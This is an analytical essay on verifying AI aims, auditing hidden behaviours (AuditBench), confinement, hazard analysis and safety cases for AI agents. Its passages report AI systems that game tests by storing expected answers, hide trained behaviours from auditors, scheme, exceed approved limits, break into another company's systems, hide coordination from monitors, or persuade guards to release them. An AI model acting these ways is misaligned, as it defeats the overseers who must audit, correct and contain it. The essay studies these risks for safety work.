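Bostrom and Yudkowsky's main example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers could not have stored a good move for every position. Chess has very roughly 10<sup>44</sup> legal positions, and Deep Blue would have needed more than 10<sup>28</sup> years to examine them all at its speed of about 200 million a second. If the programmers had stored the moves they thought good, Deep Blue would also have played no better than they did, and none of them was a world champion.

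Deep Blue instead searched through its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those, and so on. It scored the position at the end of each sequence and chose the move that left it best off against the strongest replies. The programmers could not do this calculation themselves, so they could not predict how the machine would respond to a particular attack on its king. But they had good reason to expect its moves would tend to lead to winning positions.

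Much of that confidence came from chess itself. The rules are fixed and complete, so the program could work out the exact position each move would produce. Anyone who knows the rules can check whether a position is checkmate. The programmers had also written the scoring method, so they did not have to infer what the machine was trying to do. They could play as many test games as they had time for, because a lost game does no harm.

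Even with these advantages, they could claim only that Deep Blue would tend to win. It lost its first match against Kasparov in 1996 by four points to two, and it lost one of the six games in the match it won. That record is excellent for a chess player, but regulators would not license a power plant that failed as often.

A general agent lacks most of what made chess easy. Its predictions about the world are approximate, and people keep changing the world while it acts. No rule determines whether an outcome is harmful, and some harms take years to appear. Its makers can run many simulated tests, but a realistic test of a dangerous action may cause the damage they want to prevent.

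Some tasks are closer to chess. If a user asks for a mathematical proof in a formal language, a simple program can check every step, so it does not matter what the agent was trying to do. Computer code is harder to check, because an agent may pass a set of tests by storing the expected answers instead of solving the problem, which leaves the user with code that works only for the tested cases.

The largest difference is how the system gets its aims. Developers of modern AI adjust billions of numbers automatically until the system's outputs score well, and nobody writes down what each number is for. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, contrasts this with Deep Blue, whose builders could have explained every number in the program. It puts today's understanding of AI at less than a thousandth of that level,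 but notes that nobody calculated the figure.

### From provable aims to a reactor under a stadium

In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yampolskiy and Fox develop the argument into a research programme. They reject rules of conduct because no set of rules covers every situation, rules can interact to create loopholes, and a system could get round them if it were more intelligent than its makers. They argue that the AI "must want to cooperate", and must still want this after thousands of rounds of redesigning itself. Ideally, each version would produce a proof of its own safety for outsiders to check.

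Yampolskiy and Fox acknowledge that a single bug could void the guarantee, and that larger systems have more bugs. They also point to Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic which implies that a consistent formal system cannot in general prove that its own reasoning is sound. An AI might therefore be unable to prove that a successor that reasons the same way is safe. They also warn against giving a system one simple aim, since a machine that maximised happiness alone might wire people's brains for pleasure and neglect everything else they value.

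Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), uses the terms differently. In MIRI's *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, he compares AI with a rocket to the Moon. Safety engineers keep the rocket from exploding and provide an escape system. Alignment research corresponds to working out the trajectory, without which even a sound rocket will miss the Moon. He suggests that an early goal for the field should be learning how to program an immensely powerful computer to reliably make as much diamond as possible. Making that much diamond has little practical value, but the exercise separates the difficulty of giving a machine a definite aim from the difficulty of choosing a good one.

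Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the reactor comparison in chapter 10 of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), "A Cursed Problem", and expanded on it in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* on the book's website. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor under the stands of a Chicago sports ground, with no containment building. Fermi raised the multiplication factor, the ratio of neutrons in one generation to those in the previous one, to 1.0006. The reaction then doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, increasing about 16,000-fold.

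Fermi had predicted this. He also knew that a small fraction of neutrons emerge seconds late, and that these slow the growth enough for people to control it. Above a multiplication factor of about 1.0065, the reaction can grow without the late neutrons, and it does so much too fast to control. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that Fermi's understanding prevented a disaster, and that inspectors and rulebooks could not have prevented one without it. They think AI developers are nowhere near Fermi's level of understanding.

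Yudkowsky and Soares give too little credit to ordinary precautions. Fermi also had emergency control rods and a few men standing by to pour a cadmium solution over the pile. But understanding helped there too, since he could choose cadmium knowing that it absorbs neutrons. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that he could have been wrong. They point out that the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb expected one form of lithium in it to be inert, and that the explosion was three times as powerful as planned.

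The book has its own version of the Deep Blue example. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares point out that we can be sure the chess program Stockfish will beat any human without knowing which moves it will play. In the 2014 paper, this kind of prediction was a reason to think that engineers might one day trust a general AI, whereas in the book it is a reason to expect that people would lose a conflict with one.

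### Can anyone read the aims of a trained network?

Bostrom and Yudkowsky suggested that people might be able to verify an AI's aims by inspecting its design, but warned in the same paper that this might fail for neural networks. They imagined a bank whose software rejects black applicants although it receives no information about race. An auditor could inspect a decision tree and find that it relied on applicants' addresses, but might find it nearly impossible to learn why a neural network rejected the same applicants. The most general AI systems are now built from neural networks, so the proposal depends on whether researchers can find out what such a network is trying to do.

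*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an automated auditor could discover a behaviour that researchers had trained a model to conceal. The researchers implanted one of 14 behaviours in each copy of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model that anyone can download. One copy subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, for example, and another agreed with users even when they were wrong. They implanted each behaviour by training on either sample conversations or invented documents that described it. They then used two methods of training the models not to confess, which made 56 models.

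The auditor was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model, with or without an extra tool, then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

| What the auditor could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
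| Chat, plus many messages that the model wrote in the role of a user | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many answers whose opening words the tool had chosen | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a change to the model's internal activity meant to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools work from outside the network. Tools that read or alter its internal activity helped with some models, but not as much. On models trained with invented documents and the weaker method against confession, five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

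Finding a clue was often easier than interpreting it. A sparse autoencoder, one of the internal tools, breaks a network's activity into features that people can try to label. In a model that cheated on programming problems, it found features related to the format of such problems, but the auditor asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Trying to make the models more honest was worse than doing nothing, because they often admitted to faults they did not have and the auditor followed these false leads.

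These results could understate or overstate how well real audits would work. Haiku 4.5 is a fairly small model, and a better auditor might make better use of the same clues. But Sheshadri and colleagues caution that narrow training of this kind may leave traces that are easier to find than those of behaviour that develops gradually. They also implanted behaviours, which are not quite the same as aims, since a model that flatters everyone may have no aim beyond producing the next sentence.

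Every model in the benchmark had something to hide, and the auditor's instructions were to find it. A company about to release a system has a harder question, which is whether there is anything to find. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous hidden behaviour, and an audit detects it 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. The chance that a model which passes is dangerous is then

(0.1 × 0.42) / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) = 4.5%.

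With a detection rate of 22.2%, the audit reduces the risk from 10% to 8.0%, which is not nearly enough to support a claim of safety. Repeating the audit would help only to the extent that the repeats do not all miss the same behaviour. An auditor that always makes ten guesses would also raise many false alarms about harmless models.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that no finite set of behavioural tests can establish a model's underlying alignment if the model can recognise when it is being tested. That is a good reason to examine the model's internals, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such research, points out that several mechanisms can explain the same behaviour. Researchers who find the circuit that makes a model refuse dangerous requests can study and alter it, but they still do not know whether the model's behaviour reflects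 what people intended. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) adds that a wrong or incomplete interpretation can give false confidence.

Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in this field, no longer sees a way to reliably understand in depth what AI systems are thinking, according to Wiblin's introduction to their interview. Nanda still expects the tools to be useful as one of several imperfect safeguards. Researchers can already identify many of the concepts a network is processing by inspecting its activity.

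### Is this the same problem in another place?

Verifying an aim would be much easier than verifying behaviour if the system kept its aim in one identifiable place and used it in every context. Deep Blue came close to this, because an engineer could study its scoring method once rather than for every chess position. Nobody has found an equivalent in a large language model that would let them predict how it will act in every context. If a system's "aim" is only a summary of what it does in many contexts, engineers have to check those contexts to verify it, which is no easier than verifying behaviour.

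In *AuditBench*, some models gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and treated everyone else normally. The auditor rarely discovered this through ordinary chat, because it would have had to think of claiming to work there, which is the problem of unforeseen contexts again. None of the internal tools helped. But when a tool made the models write messages as a user, the users they wrote said they worked at Anthropic. With this clue, the auditor identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. Studying a system can therefore reveal a context that nobody listed beforehand, at least when training has left traces of it in the model's output.

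Verification also has mathematical limits. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof by Agarwal that checking whether a system has a given alignment property for every possible input is NP-hard for simple feed-forward networks, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. For systems that can run any program, the problem is undecidable, so no method can solve every case at all. These results rule out a universal test, but engineers may still be able to verify a particular system designed to be easy to check, such as the simple braking controller in a driverless car.

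Bostrom and Yudkowsky's proposal covers only part of what can go wrong, because a system with a verified aim could still be unsafe. The operators at Three Mile Island had the right aim but a false belief about how much water the reactor contained. A general system in an unfamiliar setting could make the same kind of mistake, so its makers would need separate evidence that it predicts consequences well or recognises when it cannot.

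Its defenders can fairly answer that bad aims are the greater danger, because a capable system with bad aims may use its abilities to avoid correction, which a well-meaning system that makes a mistake will usually accept. *Won't AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, also on the book's website, similarly points out that nuclear weapons do not make their own plans. It adds that others can learn from a reactor accident, but humanity might not survive a failure with a superhuman AI. Steven Adler's review of the book compares this problem to landing a probe on Mars, where engineers' tests can only approximate the real conditions.

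The defenders also deny that they are asking for perfection. Yampolskiy and Fox wanted mathematical proof where possible, but *AGI Ruin*, a later statement of the pessimistic view, drops that demand. It argues that, with present techniques, developers are not on course to build even a powerful AI that can be relied on not to kill nearly everyone. On this view, the expected failure is so large that lowering the standard of proof would not save anyone.

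### Limiting what the system can affect

If nobody can verify a system's aims, its makers might limit what it can do, as reactor designers do with a containment. Yampolskiy and Fox describe a strict version in which a confined AI may answer only "safe questions". In their example, a scientist has two possible cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to develop and test, and asks the AI which to try first. Because a person devised both cures and will test them anyway, a bad answer can delay the right cure by three years at most.

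This protects people whatever the AI is trying to do, but it works because the answer is a single choice between two options that people already understand. Each further yes-or-no choice doubles the number of possible answers, so twenty such choices give more than a million. A useful computer program or a plan for a factory contains far more choices than that, and no committee could approve every version in advance.

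An alternative is to let the AI propose a complicated plan and check it before anyone acts on it. *A list of core AI safety problems* suggests using mathematical proof techniques called formal methods to check each plan against a written specification. The checker could be simple enough to verify even if the planner is not, and nobody would have to know the planner's aims. This seems the most promising solution to the problem, because requirements are often much simpler than the designs that satisfy them. But somebody still has to write the specification and a model of the world in which to test the plan. The paper also suggests using human reactions to simulated results to find safety requirements that people had forgotten, which implies that the first list of requirements would be incomplete.

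Yampolskiy and Fox reply that confinement can only be a stopgap, though it may be useful until superhuman systems exist. A system more intelligent than its guards might persuade them to release it, and complete physical isolation is impossible. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* cites evidence that AI agents can hide their coordination inside ordinary-looking messages, which makes it difficult to watch several systems at once.

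Much of the disagreement is about how long that period lasts and what people could do during it. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* accepts that training may give AI systems strange aims, but finds this less worrying than Yudkowsky and Soares do, especially for systems of intermediate ability that could help with safety research. Imperfect audits and limits might be enough to get useful work from such systems. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AI can help much with alignment, because people have no good way to judge the solutions it would propose.

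*Why not just read the AI's thoughts?* also doubts that developers would respond well to a warning. It allows that, with a great deal of luck, researchers might build alarms that catch a fraction of an AI's deceptive thoughts. But it asks whether everyone would stop when an alarm went off, or whether engineers would retrain the system until it learned to hide those thoughts and the alarm went quiet. The history of reactors gives this worry some support. Engineers had measured the control-rod effect more than two years before the Chernobyl explosion, and the rods were still in use when it happened.

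## Applying hazard analysis and safety cases to general-purpose AI

Companies already give general-purpose agents access to their code and computers, although nobody can yet verify what such an agent is trying to do. Some safety engineers and AI researchers think adapted versions of hazard analysis and safety cases can still help. Assessors would trace how an agent could cause harm, estimate how likely each path is, and use the results to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. They would need to know how often the agent misbehaves, but would not have to determine its aims.

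### From hazard to harm

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes risk modeling as a combination of scenario building, which sets out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, and risk estimation, which gives those steps a likelihood and a severity. Touzet and colleagues object that most public estimates for AI stop at measuring what a model can do. An AI model's score on hacking tasks is an input to a risk model, as the amount of fuel in a reactor is, but it does not show how often people will be hurt, which also depends on who uses the AI model, what they attack and what obstacles they face.

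The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 built its estimates from the failure rates of pumps and valves. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* why this method doesn't work for a neural network. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers and combine their failure rates, but a neural network has no such parts. It may also fail in ways that no event tree includes, and its developers change it with every round of training. The paper compares assessing such a system to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

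Wisakanto and colleagues at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment keep the structure of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) but give up much of its precision. Their assessors search for hazards using a taxonomy of the system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could affect. They trace pathways forwards from the system to possible harms, and backwards from harms to what would make them possible. For each pathway, they choose a likelihood band and a severity band, each up to an order of magnitude wide, and record the evidence and assumptions behind the choice. A workbook then combines the estimates into a report card.

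*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report that draws on a workshop with 22 experts, points out that this method covers hazards from incompetence as well as competence. For example, an assessor would ask what happens if an agent is bad at managing a company's backups, and what happens if it is good at getting into them.

### One pathway, with numbers

Wisakanto and colleagues mention an AI system that gains unauthorised access to sensitive information. Assessors can use analysis to identify possible routes to that access, then test which ones work. Suppose a company's coding agent does 10,000 tasks a year on a network that also holds customer records. On one task it meets an obstacle and, while looking for a way round it, finds a password to the records and copies them to an outside website. The figures below are invented, but the last column shows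 where an assessor could look for real ones.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks per year | 10,000 | 10,000 | The company's logs |
| The agent tries to reach the records | 1 in 10,000 tasks | 1 in 1,000 tasks | Tests of the agent and logs of past tasks |
| The access controls let it in | 1 in 100 attempts | 1 in 10 attempts | Security testers who try to break in |
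| The monitor fails to stop the copying in time | 1 in 10 times | Every time | Drills with planted misbehaviour |
| Cost of a leak | $1 million | $10 million | Records of leaks at other companies |

The low estimates give

10,000 × 0.0001 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 leaks per year,

or one in 1,000 years, and the high estimates give one leak every year. Once the cost is included, the expected loss is somewhere between $1,000 and $10 million a year. Four modest uncertainties, each a factor of ten, have multiplied into a factor of 10,000.

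The four true values are unlikely to all lie at the same end of their bands. If the errors are independent, and each value is equally likely to fall anywhere in its band on a logarithmic scale, there is a 90% chance that the loss is between about $11,000 and $900,000. This range is precise enough to compare the risk with a much larger one, but not to decide whether a $200,000 monitor is worth buying.

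The errors may well not be independent, however. If the agent is more capable than its assessors think, it may find more ways through the access controls and also be harder to monitor, so both estimates will be too low. Touzet and colleagues say that published work on AI risk tends to overlook such dependencies. Jackson and colleagues discuss one remedy, a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of which events depend on which others, with a probability for each event given the ones it depends on. New evidence about the agent's abilities would then change the estimates for both the access controls and the monitor. But experts have to supply many of these conditional probabilities, and it is hard to get reliable ones from them.

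Real incidents provide some evidence about the middle rows of the table. Bouke (2026) examined 22 cases in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*. In 13 of them the agent carried on when it could have stopped, and in 20 its surroundings allowed an action outside its approved limits to take effect. Attempts that access controls block are much less likely to become known incidents, so 20 out of 22 is not the controls' failure rate. Evaluations could correct for this by also counting blocked attempts, but Bouke found none that reported all the data needed to estimate the whole process.

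Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, study one of the most serious risks, loss of control inside an AI company. They define it as a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt an AI system's changes in time to prevent serious harm. They think quantitative modelling fails for this risk because there is no established way to divide the path to such an event into steps, no catastrophe of this kind has happened yet, and tests of models' tendencies are too immature to supply the numbers. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds only "weak plausibility" for most of the components of such a scenario, and recommends that institutions keep monitoring them.

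Regulators have nevertheless begun to ask for risk models. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for the makers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" methods, but Jackson and colleagues say the code does not define them and that experts have not agreed on what they are.

### A hazard analysis of a coding agent

Assessors can look for weaknesses without estimating any probabilities. Carlucci and colleagues applied Leveson's method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), to a coding agent used inside a generic AI company that they reconstructed from public documents. They assumed the company already has safeguards, including logs, automated monitoring, restricted permissions and human review of code before it enters the codebase.

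The diagram by Carlucci and colleagues has three controllers. A safety and security team oversees the software engineers and the agent, the engineers direct the agent, and both the engineers and the agent change the codebase. One danger they found was that the team's command to shut down the agent could work but come too late to prevent the damage. The warning might sit in a queue, or the company's procedure for approving a shutdown might take too long.

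A list of component failures would miss this accident, because the monitor, the team and the command all work. The delay can matter a great deal with a fast agent. Carlucci and colleagues point out a 30-minute monitoring delay in the published material, during which an agent that issued a command every ten seconds would issue 180 commands.

They also used functional resonance analysis, a related method for finding problems that can build up while everyone does their job more or less as usual. Engineers give the agent tasks, permissions limit what it can do, reviewers approve its code, and a monitor examines its sessions. The same policies govern all four controls. Over several months, managers might grant exceptions to the permissions, remove monitoring rules that had never caught anything, and leave the review process unchanged while the amount of code grew. Each decision would be reasonable,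 but together they would weaken the safeguards.

Another weakness is in the human review. The reviewer receives the agent's code together with the agent's explanation of it, and even a careful reviewer may check the code against the explanation and miss something the explanation leaves out. The monitor may not help, because it examines a session after it has ended, and the code may already be in use by the time it gives a warning.

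Carlucci and colleagues also checked the plans that AI companies publish. The public documents named someone who could expand the use of a model before an audit, but nobody with the matching authority to restrict it. Companies may have such a person without saying so publicly. This is one of the more useful findings because outsiders can at least ask about it.

There is still little evidence that these methods work better than a plain list. Carlucci and colleagues judged the results themselves and had no operating data from a real company. They rejected fault trees and other conventional methods on theoretical grounds, without trying them on the same agent. A careful engineer might have put "stop command arrives late" on a plain list too. Such a list is more likely to miss the gradual weakening of several safeguards, because no single event starts it. But functional resonance analysis assumes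 that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it does not cover an agent that deliberately evades its monitor.

Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts would probably draw a different diagram and find different hazards. They also used a language model to suggest how each dangerous command might arise, and warn that this can skew which causes people consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) examines this problem by applying STPA to AI-assisted safety tools. The hazards it identifies include a tampered system description that steers the analysis, and a report emailed with errors still unresolved.

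*From Silos to Systems* (2024), an earlier study, drew on access that Carlucci and colleagues lacked. It provides a guideline for using STPA on AI, based on close work with the teams that had built several AI systems, from a simple statistical early-warning system to image-generation platforms. A similar study inside a company that builds the most advanced models would be much better evidence than another analysis of public documents.

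### Making the safety case

A hazard analysis identifies what could go wrong, and developers then need to explain in a safety case why the system is safe enough to use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), which sketches one for an advanced general-purpose model. Its top claim is that the system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Under that claim are two hazardous events, one in which the model helps someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and one in which it only pretends to share its developers' aims. For each event, the developers argue that they have controlled the danger during development, at release and afterwards, and they support each argument with evidence such as test results.

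The weapons hazard arises because a model learns about dangerous materials from the enormous collection of text it trains on, and developers cannot remove every relevant passage. They therefore use people's ratings of the model's answers to train it to refuse dangerous requests. This works imperfectly, so they add a technique called deliberative alignment to reduce the remaining risk. Someone with the authority to do so must then accept what is left, including the side effect that training on people's ratings can make a model flatter its users.

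Feakins and colleagues criticize most published safety cases for general-purpose AI models for starting too late. In these cases, developers argue that a finished model is safe to release because their tests found nothing dangerous in it. Aerospace engineers test how propellers withstand a bird strike, but their confidence also comes from the decisions they made while designing the engine. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to document their choices in the same way, from before training until they retire the model.

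Feakins and colleagues also find faults in the arguments. One published safety case claims that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks and cites evidence, but does not explain why that evidence is enough. Another approach considers only catastrophes, such as events that cause billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. They ask when a badly specified goal would become a hazard under that definition, since the same flaw might do minor harm in one place and enormous harm in another.

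Their main criticism is sound, but records of the design process are less useful for AI than for an engine. An engineer can explain why a thicker blade survives a bird strike, but Touzet and colleagues point out that AI developers have no such blueprint. Until someone shows how a training decision affected the model's behaviour, a record of that decision shows little more than that the developers were careful. Showing the effect usually requires more tests.

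Deciding how much remaining risk is acceptable is also hard. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, in which deliberative alignment reduced a model's scheming from over 10% to under 1%. If a rate of 0.5% held in ordinary use, an agent doing a million tasks a year would scheme in 5,000 of them. British safety law requires companies to reduce risks until further reductions would cost grossly more than they were worth. Feakins and colleagues think this principle makes it easier to deal with a tiny chance of human extinction, where the harm seems infinite. But if the harm were infinite, no cost of preventing it would be disproportionate, so somebody would still have to put a finite value on extinction.

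A carmaker can derive many of its safety requirements from ISO 26262, but AI developers have no equivalent standard. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists ISO 42001, which covers how organisations manage AI, among the standards that inform its approach. Such a standard can require a company to assess its risks without specifying how safe a model must be.

Companies already face such decisions about training as well as release. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on hold while it looked for "more evidence of alignment" in smaller runs, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It also paused many other workloads until they met stricter security requirements.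 OpenAI's post *Path to Astra* gives 28 August as the date the large run restarted. In a safety case for such a run, the company would have to specify beforehand how much evidence was enough and which results would stop the training.

Bloomfield (2026), in *Understanding*, generalises one of the British nuclear regulator's principles into a requirement that decision makers understand the risks well enough to make a valid decision and accept responsibility for it. They demonstrate that understanding through the safety case. Bloomfield worries that automated tools will produce more documents, faster, while fewer people understand what is in them. A nuclear plant's owner could use a language model to write a tidy safety case for a new cooling pump, but would not meet Bloomfield's requirement until the people who signed it could explain its assumptions and say what evidence would change their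 minds.

### Can anyone assess a system without a stated use?

The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf and others object that nobody can assess a system without a defined operating envelope, the range of uses and conditions it is meant for. A safety case concerns a given application in a given environment, and a general-purpose model has neither. Jackson and colleagues describe the same difficulty in general terms. Engineers can specify and bound the ways a system may fail in nuclear power and aerospace, but they cannot do this for a general-purpose model in an open-ended setting. On this view, developers have to narrow the uses first, much as the makers of driverless cars choose an operational design domain.

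Suppose a hospital wants a model to summarise patients' letters for doctors. An assessor can ask what happens if the summary omits an allergy or attributes one patient's illness to another. Doctors can say how serious each mistake would be, and testers can collect a few thousand letters and count the mistakes. They could do none of this if the same model's only stated use were "helping people with text".

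But a narrow assessment covers only the use it describes. The hospital's staff may start asking the model about drug doses because it is convenient and usually right. Some dangers also do not depend on how the hospital uses the model. Someone could steal a copy and use it without the hospital's limits, or the model could misbehave during training, before any hospital has it. Koopman and Widen object to safety cases for driverless cars on similar grounds.

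Defenders of the adapted methods reply that assessors can set boundaries in other ways. Carlucci and colleagues drew the boundary around the company, where they could identify the engineers, the agent and the codebase. Wisakanto and colleagues organise the search by what the system can do and what it could affect, so assessors do not have to list every request people might make. Nuclear engineers similarly group accidents by their effect on the core.

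The reply is only partly convincing, because physics limits the possible effects on a reactor core, and no comparable law shows that a taxonomy of AI harms is complete. Limits on what a system can access give a safety case better support. An agent with no internet connection and no access to customer records cannot copy them to a website, whatever its task. Khlaaf's remedy is therefore the sensible place for a hospital or a bank to start. Companies that sell one model for every purpose will also need the broader methods, and should expect them to miss some hazards.

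### When safeguards share a weakness

Most AI companies do not expect any single safeguard to work every time, so they use several. Imagine three layers: training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, a filter that checks its answers, and a monitor that watches what it does. Each fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together in

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

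or 0.1% of cases. If all the failures come from one shared weakness, the three layers fail together up to 10% of the time, and the second and third add nothing.

Even a small overlap in the causes of failure can make the layers much less effective together. Suppose a tenth of each layer's failures have a cause common to all three, perhaps a style of request that none of the developers tested. All three layers then fail together in about 1.1% of cases, 11 times the rate calculated by assuming independent failures. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would lower the rate only to about 1.0%. The company would do better to spend the money on a layer that fails for different reasons, as the reactor owner would with the diesel generators.

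*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines which methods of making AI systems safe are likely to fail together by comparing seven methods against seven conditions. One condition is that nobody is willing to spend money or give up performance to use the method. The others are very high or suddenly increasing capabilities, early deception by the model, collusion between AI systems, broad misbehaviour that develops after training on a narrow bad example, tasks whose results are as hard to judge as to produce, and good behaviour that does not carry over from training to new situations.

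| Method | How it is supposed to work | Conditions in which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate the model's answers, and training favours the better ones | 5 of 7 |
| AI feedback | Another model rates the answers by written principles | 6 of 7 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 of 7 |
| Debate | Two models argue before a human judge | 5 of 7, and 1 unclear |
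| Representation engineering | Developers find and change internal activity linked to ideas such as honesty | 2 of 7 |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals | 1 of 7, and 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among AI systems, and new systems learn from the combined results | 2 of 7 |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are the cheapest methods, but they share the most weaknesses, five in all, so Dung and Mai conclude that relying on them alone carries high risk. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer weaknesses, but both are likely to be so expensive, or reduce performance so much, that companies may not use them. Debate and representation engineering look like a better pair, because the table lists only one weakness they share, which is that good behaviour may not carry over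 to new situations. All the methods except Scientist AI have that weakness. Nobody has yet shown that the two work together in a leading model.

Dung and Mai reached these judgements by reasoning about each method, and they call the analysis exploratory. Counting conditions also doesn't show how likely each one is. In at least one place, their table is more optimistic than their text. The table treats iterated amplification as free of deception and collusion, but they write in the text that the AI systems involved may be prone to both. The general warning still holds, because three of the methods plainly depend on the same kind of training and on somebody being able to judge the results.

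Dung and Mai left out monitoring and other controls on deployed models. These could be valuable because some do not depend on how the model learned to behave. For example, a network with no route to customer records protects them from both deceptive and confused agents. The agent's environment lacked that kind of barrier in 20 of Bouke's 22 incidents. The barrier also has to stay in place, and Carlucci and colleagues describe how people might grant one exception after another as they come to trust the agent.

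## Can testing show that unforeseen failures are rare?

An incomplete list of hazards matters less if the missing hazards hardly ever cause harm. Engineers could try to show this without identifying them, by running the system and counting every failure, whatever its cause. This would take a great deal of running time, and the test conditions would have to resemble those in which the system is later used.

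### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, statisticians usually take the value of *p* at which such a record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so

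*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, a toaster maker who ran 3,000 cycles without a fire could claim with 95% confidence that fires happen less than once in 1,000 cycles. If fires were more frequent, fewer than one in 20 such tests would finish without one. This 95% confidence is not a 95% probability that the toaster is safe, because that probability also depends on what the maker knew about the toaster beforehand.

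*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a study from the American research organisation RAND, applies the same reasoning to driverless cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. To show with 95% confidence that its cars had a death rate no higher than this, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

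Even a good car would probably fail this test. If its true death rate were 20% below the human rate, it would have only a 9% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. The company would then have to count deaths and compare rates, which takes far more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated the miles needed for three kinds of claim, all at 95% confidence:

| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
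|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human rate, after a test with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than the human rate, when it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row gives the company an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Testing crash and injury rates takes fewer miles because these events are more common than deaths. Waymo, the robotaxi company that began as Google's self-driving car project, judged in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) that 6.1 million miles with trained operators aboard were enough to detect moderate to large differences in minor crashes. Minor crashes are a useful early guide only to dangers that also cause them, so a car that rarely has minor crashes could still have a rare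 fault that kills people at high speed.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could establish safety by test driving before release. Fleets have grown since then. Waymo (2026) reported in March 2026 that it was driving over 4 million miles a week. At that pace, 275 million miles would take about 16 months, but 11 billion would still take more than 50 years. Most of those miles also come after release, so they can't inform the decision to release the car.

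### Systems that may almost never fail

Aircraft engineers faced a harder version of this problem much earlier. Suppose the software that controls an airliner is allowed to fail dangerously at most once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, testers would need 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take about 342,000 years on one computer, or 342 years on a thousand running side by side.

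In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA examined two ways to avoid the need for excessive testing. The first was reliability growth modelling, in which engineers fix each fault they find, track the increasing time between failures, and extrapolate the trend. Butler and Finelli found that this method did not remove the need.

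The other way was to have separate teams write several versions of the program. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But, as with the two diesel generators, failures can have shared causes. If these account for 1% of each version's failures, both versions fail together about once in 10 million hours. Butler and Finelli argued that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at these levels of reliability. Checking the assumption directly would require running both versions for billions of hours, which writing two versions was meant to avoid.

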